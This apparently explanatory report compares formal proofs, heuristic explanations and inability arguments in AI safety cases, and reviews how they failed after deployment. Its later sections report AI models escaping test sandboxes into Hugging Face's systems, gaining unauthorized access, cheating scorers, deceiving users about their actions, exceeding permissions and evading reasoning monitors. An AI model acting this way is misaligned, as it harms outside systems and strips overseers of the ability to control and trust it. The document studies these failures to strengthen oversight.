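The error a proof has to allow for can be much larger than the error that typically occurs. Suppose 10,000 incidental effects each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. If nobody can rule out that they all have the same sign, the proof has to allow for a total of 100. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer could at worst double an error, then after 30 layers the proof has to allow for an error about a billion times larger, even if the layers barely increase it in practice.

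Gross and colleagues saw this happen with a single layer. Attention in their networks comes from multiplying several matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless. They could avoid this only by multiplying the matrices out, the work they had hoped to save. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees.

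For the third step, ARC relies on examples from other fields. Everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. Nobody can prove that the output of certain cryptographic hash functions behaves as if it were random, either. Christiano and colleagues add that ruling out all unnoticed correlations usually takes completely different techniques from making an estimate. These examples show that proof is extremely hard in some cases, but not that it is extremely hard for every large network, particularly if the developer can choose how to train it.

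Work on a real language model supports ARC's view so far. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features. On a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer of one type, but no meaningful bound for the whole model.

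Much of the looseness came from several features acting on the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total at a typical unit. The researchers raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy by penalizing overlap during training. They also raised it to 80 per cent, but this increased the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's activity by about 20 per cent. So the size of the error terms depends partly on how people describe the network, and we can't tell from ARC's argument how far a better description could shrink them.

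### What verifiers can do now

Most formal verification of neural networks requires much less than a complete explanation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute stated properties within a time limit. The 2026 contest had 24 main benchmarks and 13 programs, while the 2025 contest had 16 main benchmarks and eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

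The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or about 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading programs, it follows bounds through the network and splits a problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose. Its bounds are linear formulas instead of fixed ranges, so in the two-input example it would keep track of the x₁ shared by r₁ and r₂, and could find the true maximum of 0.4 without splitting the problem.

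The largest network in the contest has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. The property to prove is that a small change to a particular photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them, does not change the network's answer. Proofs that cover a wider range of inputs involve much smaller networks. In one benchmark, the property is that a controller stays safe in every state it could be in, but the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six inputs. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only about 70,000 weights.

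Researchers have also started to prove statements about mechanisms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about a transformer's attention, such as whether the same items keep receiving the most, for every input within a bounded distance of an example. But the company's claim concerns all the instructions that customers might write, and no set of small neighbourhoods around examples comes close to covering those.

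Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its worst-case bounds stay tight. This partly answers ARC, but it tends to make the network less accurate. The competition includes networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network was right on 83.5 per cent of unaltered photographs and provably right under every allowed change on 66 per cent. When the allowed change was four times larger, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Even for networks designed to be verifiable, about 5 per cent of 60,000 attempts to verify them ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

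### Proving things about the output instead

The company might not need a proof about the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

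One version uses a gatekeeper, which allows an action only if it comes with a proof. The company's model would have to submit each piece of code with a proof that running it can't destroy a customer's data beyond recovery. The code would run only if a small proof checker accepted the proof. The disposal phrase might still make the model write destructive code, but that code could have no valid proof, so it would never reach the server. This safeguard would work regardless of the network's size and inner structure.

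Software is much better suited to proof than a trained network because programmers can design it to be verifiable. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on these ideas since 2024, and the programme has moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, explains that he cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities he wanted to fund to arrive anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, and noted that an American defence programme had shown a decade earlier that verified software can be made meaningfully secure.

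By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that let AI agents produce verified software, hardware and models at scale. She also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree soon to make powerful AI work through gatekeepers.

Both directors expect AI to make formal verification faster and cheaper, but neither estimates what a machine-written proof would cost. The competition offers some indirect evidence about cost. Over two months, two people at Stony Brook University had the AI tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the program that came second. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results from it, so AI has made it cheaper to build a good verifier.

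Making proofs easier to write helps most where a short proof exists but nobody has had the time to find it, as is often true of software. It does less to answer ARC's argument that a tight bound on a large network may have no short proof. Ammann partly agrees, writing that it may not be feasible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She puts more hope in certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, engineers can show that a system settles down by finding a quantity that always decreases, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI could search for the quantity, and a small trusted program could check that it always decreases.

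### How a proof can fail to show that a system is safe

A theorem about a network remains true when new evidence arrives, but the inference from that theorem to a safety case's claim about the world is defeasible.

The specification may leave out part of what people care about. In one of the competition's benchmarks, small networks classify sentences, for instance to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To specify the property, the benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and had a language model turn each version into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. They then asked for a proof that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The proof doesn't cover rewordings whose points fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

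The world model may be inaccurate. Another benchmark requires a proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make the problem easier, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof would show that the controller stabilizes the approximated drone, but someone would still need evidence that the real one behaves similarly. For the company, a proof that some code leaves a backup intact would be useless if the world model listed a backup that an employee had already deleted.

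The system in use may differ from the one in the proof. Many verification methods treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organizers tightened the rules in 2026, but a verdict very close to the boundary can still depend on how the machine rounds. Any later change to the weights also creates a network that the proof does not cover. Ammann therefore lists as an open problem how a regulator or customer can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

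The verifier itself may have faults. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such result and the fourth-placed verifier had 94. Another had 955, and its author attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug. The organizers want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would leave much less code to trust.

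Some work that looks like proof also contains an assumption about the network. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a computer-checked theorem to combine certificates for the blocks of a transformer. The theorem needs a limit on how much each block can amplify an error, and nobody can yet prove a suitable limit that holds for all inputs to a real transformer. *BlockCert* assumes one, uses error sizes measured on examples, and states that it does not offer a formal guarantee for every input. An auditor should treat such a result as defeasible evidence, even though a computer has checked the theorem.

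Heuristic explanations have all these problems too, and they can also fail because of unnoticed structure inside the network. A valid proof rules out that additional failure, so it is better evidence when a proof of the same claim is practical to obtain.

| | Proof about the network | Proof about each output | Heuristic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The bound holds for every input in the stated set | Every program that runs meets the specification, according to the world model | Nothing for certain; it gives a best estimate from the structure found so far |
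| What can overturn the safety claim | A flaw in the specification, the world model, the verifier, or the match with the deployed system | The same kinds of flaw | The same kinds of flaw, and any important relation that the explanation omits |
| What it costs | Seconds to an hour per property in the competition; too much for broad claims about large networks | A detailed specification and world model, and a new proof for every program | ARC hopes for about as much computation as training; so far, expert work on each type of network |
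| What size of network it reaches | Up to 138 million weights for small changes to one image; a few thousand for claims about every state | Any size, because the proof does not refer to the network | Untrained networks about 1,000 units wide, and a trained one with about 8,000 weights |

The company could also combine a proof with an explanation. In the earlier calculation, nearly all the risk came from the 1 per cent chance that the explanation was wrong, in which case the risk could be as high as 10⁻⁶. Suppose someone proved that the risk can't exceed 10⁻⁸, whatever else the network contains. That bound is ten times the company's limit, so the proof wouldn't be enough by itself. But with 99 per cent trust in the explanation, the total risk would be about 0.01 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the limit. As with the monitor, this works only if the proof and the explanation don't share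 a flaw, such as a faulty catastrophe detector.

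## How does this evidence compare with an inability argument?

Nobody can yet prove much about a large model or produce a heuristic explanation of one, so developers have mostly argued for safety by claiming that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm. Such an inability argument does not depend on what the model would choose to do. If a model cannot break into a power company's network, it is no danger to that network, whatever its motives and whoever instructs it.

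### From risk model to conclusion

The most detailed public example is a template for cyberattacks by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Novel kinds of attack are hard to test for in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. For conventional attacks, the argument has five steps:

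1. **Risk model.** The developer lists ways the model could help an attacker. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target. For example, the model might help someone with no security training to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest attacks, since a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
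2. **Proxy tasks.** Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to exploit a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.
3. **Threshold.** Evaluators estimate how well people at different skill levels do on the puzzles without the model. The model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
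4. **Evaluation.** The model attempts the puzzles alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants.
5. **Conclusion.** If the scores stay below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model can't give this attacker significant help. The developer then repeats the process for the other risk models.

Suppose apprentices solve 40 of 100 puzzles, non-experts solve 10, and non-experts with the model solve 15. The result is well below the threshold. But to support a claim about power stations, the developer must also claim that the list of attacks covers the important ones, that the puzzles resemble real attacks, and that the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. Goemans and colleagues write these additional claims into the case, but they assume a few without evidence, including that they have identified every main reason why a model might score below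 its real ability.

### How the argument can fail

Evaluators may do a poor job of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and further training on good examples can all raise scores greatly. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep trying until more effort brings little improvement, but attackers may know techniques that nobody has published. A government might also have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. A low score therefore shows only that the model can do at least this well. To allow for this, the template sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin.

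The tasks may also be unrepresentative. A model could fail at separate puzzles but still be useful in an attack that combines several skills, or it could solve the puzzles easily but fail to navigate a real network. Developers under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks that their model does badly on.

Even a good evaluation goes out of date as people build better tools around the model or fine-tune it. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some additional training. Once the improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. A new case is little help if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can then recall the model.

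Finally, a model might underperform on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues considered very unlikely for the models of 2024.

In a 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of language-model "experts" how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. For seven of them, the average answer was between 62 and 73 per cent. Such a panel is weak evidence, and the researchers expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of these doubts. But an inability argument is as defeasible as a heuristic explanation, though its evidence is much more familiar.

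### Observed failures and deduced estimates

An inability argument generalizes from failures evaluators have observed to attempts nobody has made, whereas a heuristic estimator has to derive its answer from the model's weights.

The two methods also support different claims. A heuristic estimate is an average over a stated distribution of inputs, while an inability claim covers the best the model can do for anyone who tries, including an attacker who searches for the right prompt. If the inability claim is true, the developer doesn't have to predict what users will type. That prediction was one of the weakest parts of the company's case.

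This makes inability very hard to show by testing. Suppose a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten. At 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, ten failures in a row would happen about a third of the time, yet an attacker who could try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed. More attempts would narrow this range, but they wouldn't correct for a poor prompt that the evaluators used every time.

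A single genuine success rebuts the claim that a model cannot do something. A missed correlation instead undercuts a heuristic estimate, and it can do so without any catastrophe occurring. Anyone with access to a model can find a success by accident, whereas finding a missed correlation usually requires the weights and the explanation. Outsiders can therefore challenge an inability argument much more easily than a heuristic estimate, although the person who finds the first success may be an attacker.

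Many thresholds are less brittle than this. In the example above, one more solved puzzle would raise the score from 15 to 16, which is still far below 40. The claim becomes brittle when the test is a complete attack that a model either finishes or doesn't.

### What happened to the cyber claims

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that inability arguments were reasonable for the models of the time but unlikely to remain the main focus of safety cases. They expected more capable models to cross the thresholds, so that developers would have to argue that a dangerous ability would not lead to harm. They also expected that safety cases might increasingly need a mechanistic understanding of models, because behaviour in tests could become unreliable evidence.

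For cyberattacks, the first part of this prediction came true within two years. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute found that no model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. To test longer attacks, the institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

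A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The new version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. A developer whose inability argument relied on "Cooling Tower" would have had good evidence in April but lost it by May.

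These successes do not prove that the model could take over a real company, because doubts about proxy tasks apply to successes as well as failures. A model that succeeds on a network with no active defenders might do much worse against a competent security team. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute is now building harder evaluations with active defences. But a safety case has to show that a model is safe, and a developer can no longer do that by pointing to failures on these simulations.

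In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A developer that places a model at such a level can no longer use the inability argument for that risk and has to rely on safeguards, such as restricting access to the model's full abilities.

### Claims that still stand, and scores that nobody can read

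A model can be too capable for an inability argument about one harm but not about another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, does not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This claim still stands, but it is harder to test than a cyber claim, because an evaluator can let a model attack a practice network but can't let it help make a new weapon. Such a claim may therefore survive partly because nobody can run the test that would most directly refute it.

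Sometimes the score itself is in doubt. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

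Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out attacks that would take an expert a week, or 40 hours of work. The model is well below that threshold on the lowest estimate but above it on the other two. The estimates differ only because the same behaviour was scored differently. This dependence on scoring is an undermining defeater because it casts doubt on the measurement itself.

A heuristic explanation would only partly avoid this problem. Its estimate doesn't depend on a sample of scored attempts, but it relies on the catastrophe detector, and a model that can cheat a scorer may also be able to fool the detector.

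### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

The examples so far concern people who misuse a model. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a model that might itself have harmful goals. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

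- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence for this is the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.

The argument needs only one of the two inabilities, so it would still hold if a later model became capable of stealth but remained unaware of its situation. However, the same kind of behavioural test supports both claims of inability, so one fault in the method could make both fail.

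Barrett led a six-person external review of the case, which took about four person-months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praised the case's clear structure and its authors' openness about possible defeaters. They then asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the tested skills, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

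One reason was that the tests were less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests even if it was aware, because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Most of the tests lasted only one session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions.

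The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, the model swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without their noticing.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything, because the people involved already had access to a system where one mistake could do great damage.

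These examples are less decisive than they seem. Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument was about scheming, although its headline claim covered any harm from a misaligned model. The Knight Capital loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary oversight can let a very damaging change through, and DeepMind's argument relies on such oversight to explain why a model would need exceptional stealth.

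The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They add that its gaps reflect the state of the field. But they also point out that developers are working to give their models many of the abilities that would invalidate the case, a criticism that would apply to any case of this kind. An assistant that understands its situation is more useful, so the developer should expect this inability argument to stop holding and should state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it.

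### Should a customer keep the inability branch?

In a 2026 paper on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse such a case, Google DeepMind's, for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The argument did not fit the company's situation. The company wanted to keep losses below $10 million, about a hundredth of the threshold that the reviewers had assumed for severe harm. It would also receive the model without Google's reviewers and monitors. The paper therefore suggests that the original was arguably a control case, which depends on the measures around a model, rather than an inability case.

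The team rebuilt its safety case around controls and kept the inability argument as a supporting branch. They then noticed that they were citing an argument they had described elsewhere as flawed. They saw a strong case for removing it and planned to do so in a future version. They also judged that inability arguments would probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems, pointing to the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

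Removing that branch seems right, since a weak argument can make a case look better supported than it is. Capability tests are still useful, because a test too weak to show that a model is harmless can still show that a particular control is inadequate. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish these tests so that customers know how strong an adversary their controls have to withstand.

### What each kind of evidence can support

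The company in the earlier examples can't use an inability argument for its main claim, because its customers want a model that manages their servers, and a model that can do this can also delete their data. Inability arguments work only when the harm needs more skill than the useful work does, and preferably much more, so that better tools or prompts don't immediately make the model capable of the harm. They suit claims such as "this model can't help a novice carry out that attack in the next six months".

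Unlike an inability argument, a heuristic explanation is meant for a model that is able to do harm but might do it extremely rarely. It could support a claim such as "this model will destroy data on fewer than one in a billion inputs of this kind". It gives much less protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

If such explanations become available, the company could use both kinds of evidence. Suppose it stores an extra copy of every backup with another firm. To destroy data beyond recovery, the model would now have to break into that firm's network, which is a skill that managing a customer's server does not require. The company has 99 per cent trust in its explanation, and if the explanation is wrong, the risk could be as high as 10⁻⁶ per input. Now suppose it is also 95 per cent confident that the model can't break in. If the two arguments fail independently, the total risk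 is about

0.01 × 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is half the company's limit of one in a billion. If the inability argument fails whenever the explanation does, the risk is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the inability argument has to hold in at least nine out of ten of the cases in which the explanation is wrong.

Some weaknesses affect only one of the two kinds of evidence. Poor elicitation can hide an ability from the evaluators, but it does not affect an estimate deduced from the weights. A bad rule for combining parts of an explanation does not affect whether a model fails a test.

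Both arguments share other weaknesses. If an employee gives the model a password for the backup firm, the model no longer needs to break in, and its inputs no longer match the distribution the explanation assumes. Barrett's review team raised a similar objection to Google DeepMind's case, because leaked credentials or broad permissions can supply what a model lacks. A hidden trigger could also defeat both arguments if it brings out a skill the model never shows otherwise. Evaluators who don't know the trigger will see only failures, and an explanation that omits the mechanism will give a reassuring estimate. The company would also lose much of the benefit if it used the same program to score the tests and to define a catastrophe.

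The developer can reduce this overlap by using separate scoring programs and teams, and by testing the model with the passwords and permissions that staff might grant by mistake. A hidden trigger is harder to deal with because neither team knows what to look for.

A heuristic explanation might eventually improve the inability argument. Evaluators can try only a small number of prompts and tools, but they might be able to use an estimator to deduce how often the model would succeed across a much wider range, even if successes are too rare to appear in any test. This would address the doubt about elicitation more directly than further testing would. But the company would then have one argument instead of two, and a single missed correlation could defeat it.

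## What happens when later evidence overturns the explanation?

Suppose the company's safety case passes its audit and the model goes into use. Six months later, a researcher discovers a phrase that makes the model treat a working server as one due for disposal. The risk estimate rises to ten times the company's limit, although every fact recorded in the case is still true. How well the company responds depends mostly on what it prepared before approval.

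A safety case that relies on a defeasible explanation needs a list of its assumptions and, for each one, a measurement that would show it failing, a stated result that triggers action, a person who has to act, and a fallback that does not rest on the same assumption. Writing on AI safety cases has often neglected this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving out maintenance after release, and recalls an older complaint about "safety case shelf-ware". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends one developer for saying that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after release, but asks what would make an update necessary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a case list the conditions under which it stops applying and the events that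 require a reassessment, such as a new model version or a sudden gain in capability.

Without such a list, a safety claim can lapse while everything seems to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, includes fine-tuning, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards among the changes that require a new review. Of these changes, fine-tuning matters most for a heuristic explanation, because the explanation describes one particular set of weights. Better results on every test after the model is adjusted are no evidence that the old estimate still holds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore treats "assurance renewal", which means deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system, as a separate step from improving the system.

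### Linking claims to measurements

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is violated. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their purpose as moving from the "world as imagined" by the designers to the "world as observed" on the road.

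*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to general-purpose models. It proposes a management system that helps developers write a safety case and partly automates its revision. The system combines safety performance indicators with arguments that software can check against the current state of the model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate it on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks.

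Later work supplies parts of this design. Lee and colleagues include a pattern for systems that keep changing, with alert thresholds, timestamps on all evidence, comparisons between versions, and a way to return to an earlier one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) marks claims that nobody can settle before deployment and links each to a monitor, whose results can strengthen, weaken or reopen the claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses such results to update confidence in a claim. It also describes a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy that starts from possible challenges during operation and links each to the claim it would cast doubt on.

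According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors report only whether a system has broken a constraint and don't quantify the confidence that remains. The company needs that figure. At a billion inputs a day, its explanation predicts about one output every thousand days that deletes both the data and the backups. Suppose the only alternative is a fault that would produce about one such output a day, and the company gives it a 1 per cent chance. If such an output appears on the first day, confidence in the explanation should fall from 99 per cent to about 14 per cent.

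The company's list might begin like this, with invented triggers:

| Assumption | Measurement | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data and deleting backups are unrelated | Outputs that do both | One such output | Staff take over the work |
| The explanation describes the deployed weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Any mismatch | Return to the version that the explanation covers |
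| Customers' inputs match the stated distribution | Weekly comparison with records from the trial | The share of unfamiliar inputs doubles | Allow only the tasks in the trial |
| The detector recognizes harmful outputs | Staff review of a random sample, and customers' reports of lost data | One harmful output that the detector passed | Restore data from a copy that the model can't reach |

If the first assumption fails, returning to an earlier version would be a poor fallback, because the same training may have put the shared cause in both versions. Monitors can fail too, so the templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list defeaters for both the safety monitor and the system it watches.

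The person who has to act may have good reasons to wait, especially if stopping is expensive. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are meant to remove that discretion. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the senior managers in charge of a training run also answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

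A heuristic explanation is at least easy to revise. When the researcher reports the disposal phrase, somebody first has to confirm that the mechanism exists, and the case should state whether the model keeps running in the meantime. The company can then add the mechanism to the explanation, rerun the estimator and compare the new number with its limit.

### Test environments that were not isolated

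When developers test how well a model can hack, they may switch off its usual safeguards and rely on isolation to keep it away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that this isolation had failed.

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered Hugging Face's systems. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. So for about a week after the escape, OpenAI still relied on the false premise that the test environment could contain its models, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The flaw presumably predated the escape, which would make the premise false even before any model exploited it.

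Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs because OpenAI had disclosed an accident, not because a measurement had triggered a review. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration in another organization's test environment. The affected tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the premise had been false for about three months.

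Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computation used by the activity it covers. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

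Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and OODA Loop reports that some stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that it had added tests for the behaviour.

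Isolation failed again at OpenAI in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found further ways out, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

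### Reasoning that became harder to read

The second premise weakened gradually. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) acknowledged that its results relied on being able to read and trust this reasoning. A paper from earlier that year, co-written by OpenAI researchers, had already called the method valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalls. The premise still looked sound in March 2026, when Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that 13 models had mostly failed when OpenAI told them to alter their reasoning in simple ways, such as avoiding certain words.

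Six months later, and about a year after OpenAI had put the premise in writing, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time for reasoning of moderate length, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.5 Thinking had done so 1.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. Astra also sometimes wrote less reasoning when it had information that someone was monitoring it.

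OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The premise had become less reliable but had not failed outright. OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring and began investigating other methods, including monitoring the model's internal activity.

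OpenAI did withdraw its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release, but *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that it did so because the model deceived users more often about what it had done and exceeded its permissions. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better still at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

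This case had a useful indicator, but OpenAI's published accounts don't give a fixed result at which the company would stop relying on the premise. If a safety case had set the threshold at 10 per cent, Sol would have crossed it one model before Astra. A gradual decline has no obvious point at which to act, so the developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

The two failures are also connected, because monitoring is the main fallback when isolation fails, and some of that monitoring depends on readable reasoning. OpenAI's monitors also examine models' actions and internal activity, which limits the damage. But a safety case whose only fallback was reading the model's reasoning would have lost both isolation and that fallback within two months.

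### Can anyone undo the harm or see it coming?

The company can revise its estimate at any time, but this helps only if someone can undo the harm or gets enough warning to prevent it. In the worst case described earlier, the explanation is wrong and the risk is one in a million per input. At a billion inputs a day, there would be about 42 catastrophes an hour. If the company served a hundredth of that traffic, there would be about 0.4 an hour.

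Suppose the company stops the model an hour after the first catastrophe. The expected total is then about 43 catastrophes at full scale and 1.4 at the smaller scale, compared with a thousand if all billion inputs went through. Starting small and stopping quickly together prevent nearly all of the damage, but they barely reduce the 1 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, because the company stops the model only after the first one.

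If even one catastrophic loss of data is unacceptable, the company could try to make such a loss reversible by keeping a copy of all data for 30 days where the model can't access it. This would work if customers noticed a loss within that time. A customer who opens an archive once a year would notice too late, so the company has to keep its copies for longer than a loss could plausibly go unnoticed.

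Otherwise, the company needs a warning. An output that deleted the data and the backups but left the alarm on would be one, since an operator could still step in. But the disposal phrase makes the model delete the data, delete the backups and turn off the alarm all at once, so the first sign of the fault is the catastrophe. The measurement in the first row of the table gives advance notice only of faults that usually cause partial failures before a catastrophe.

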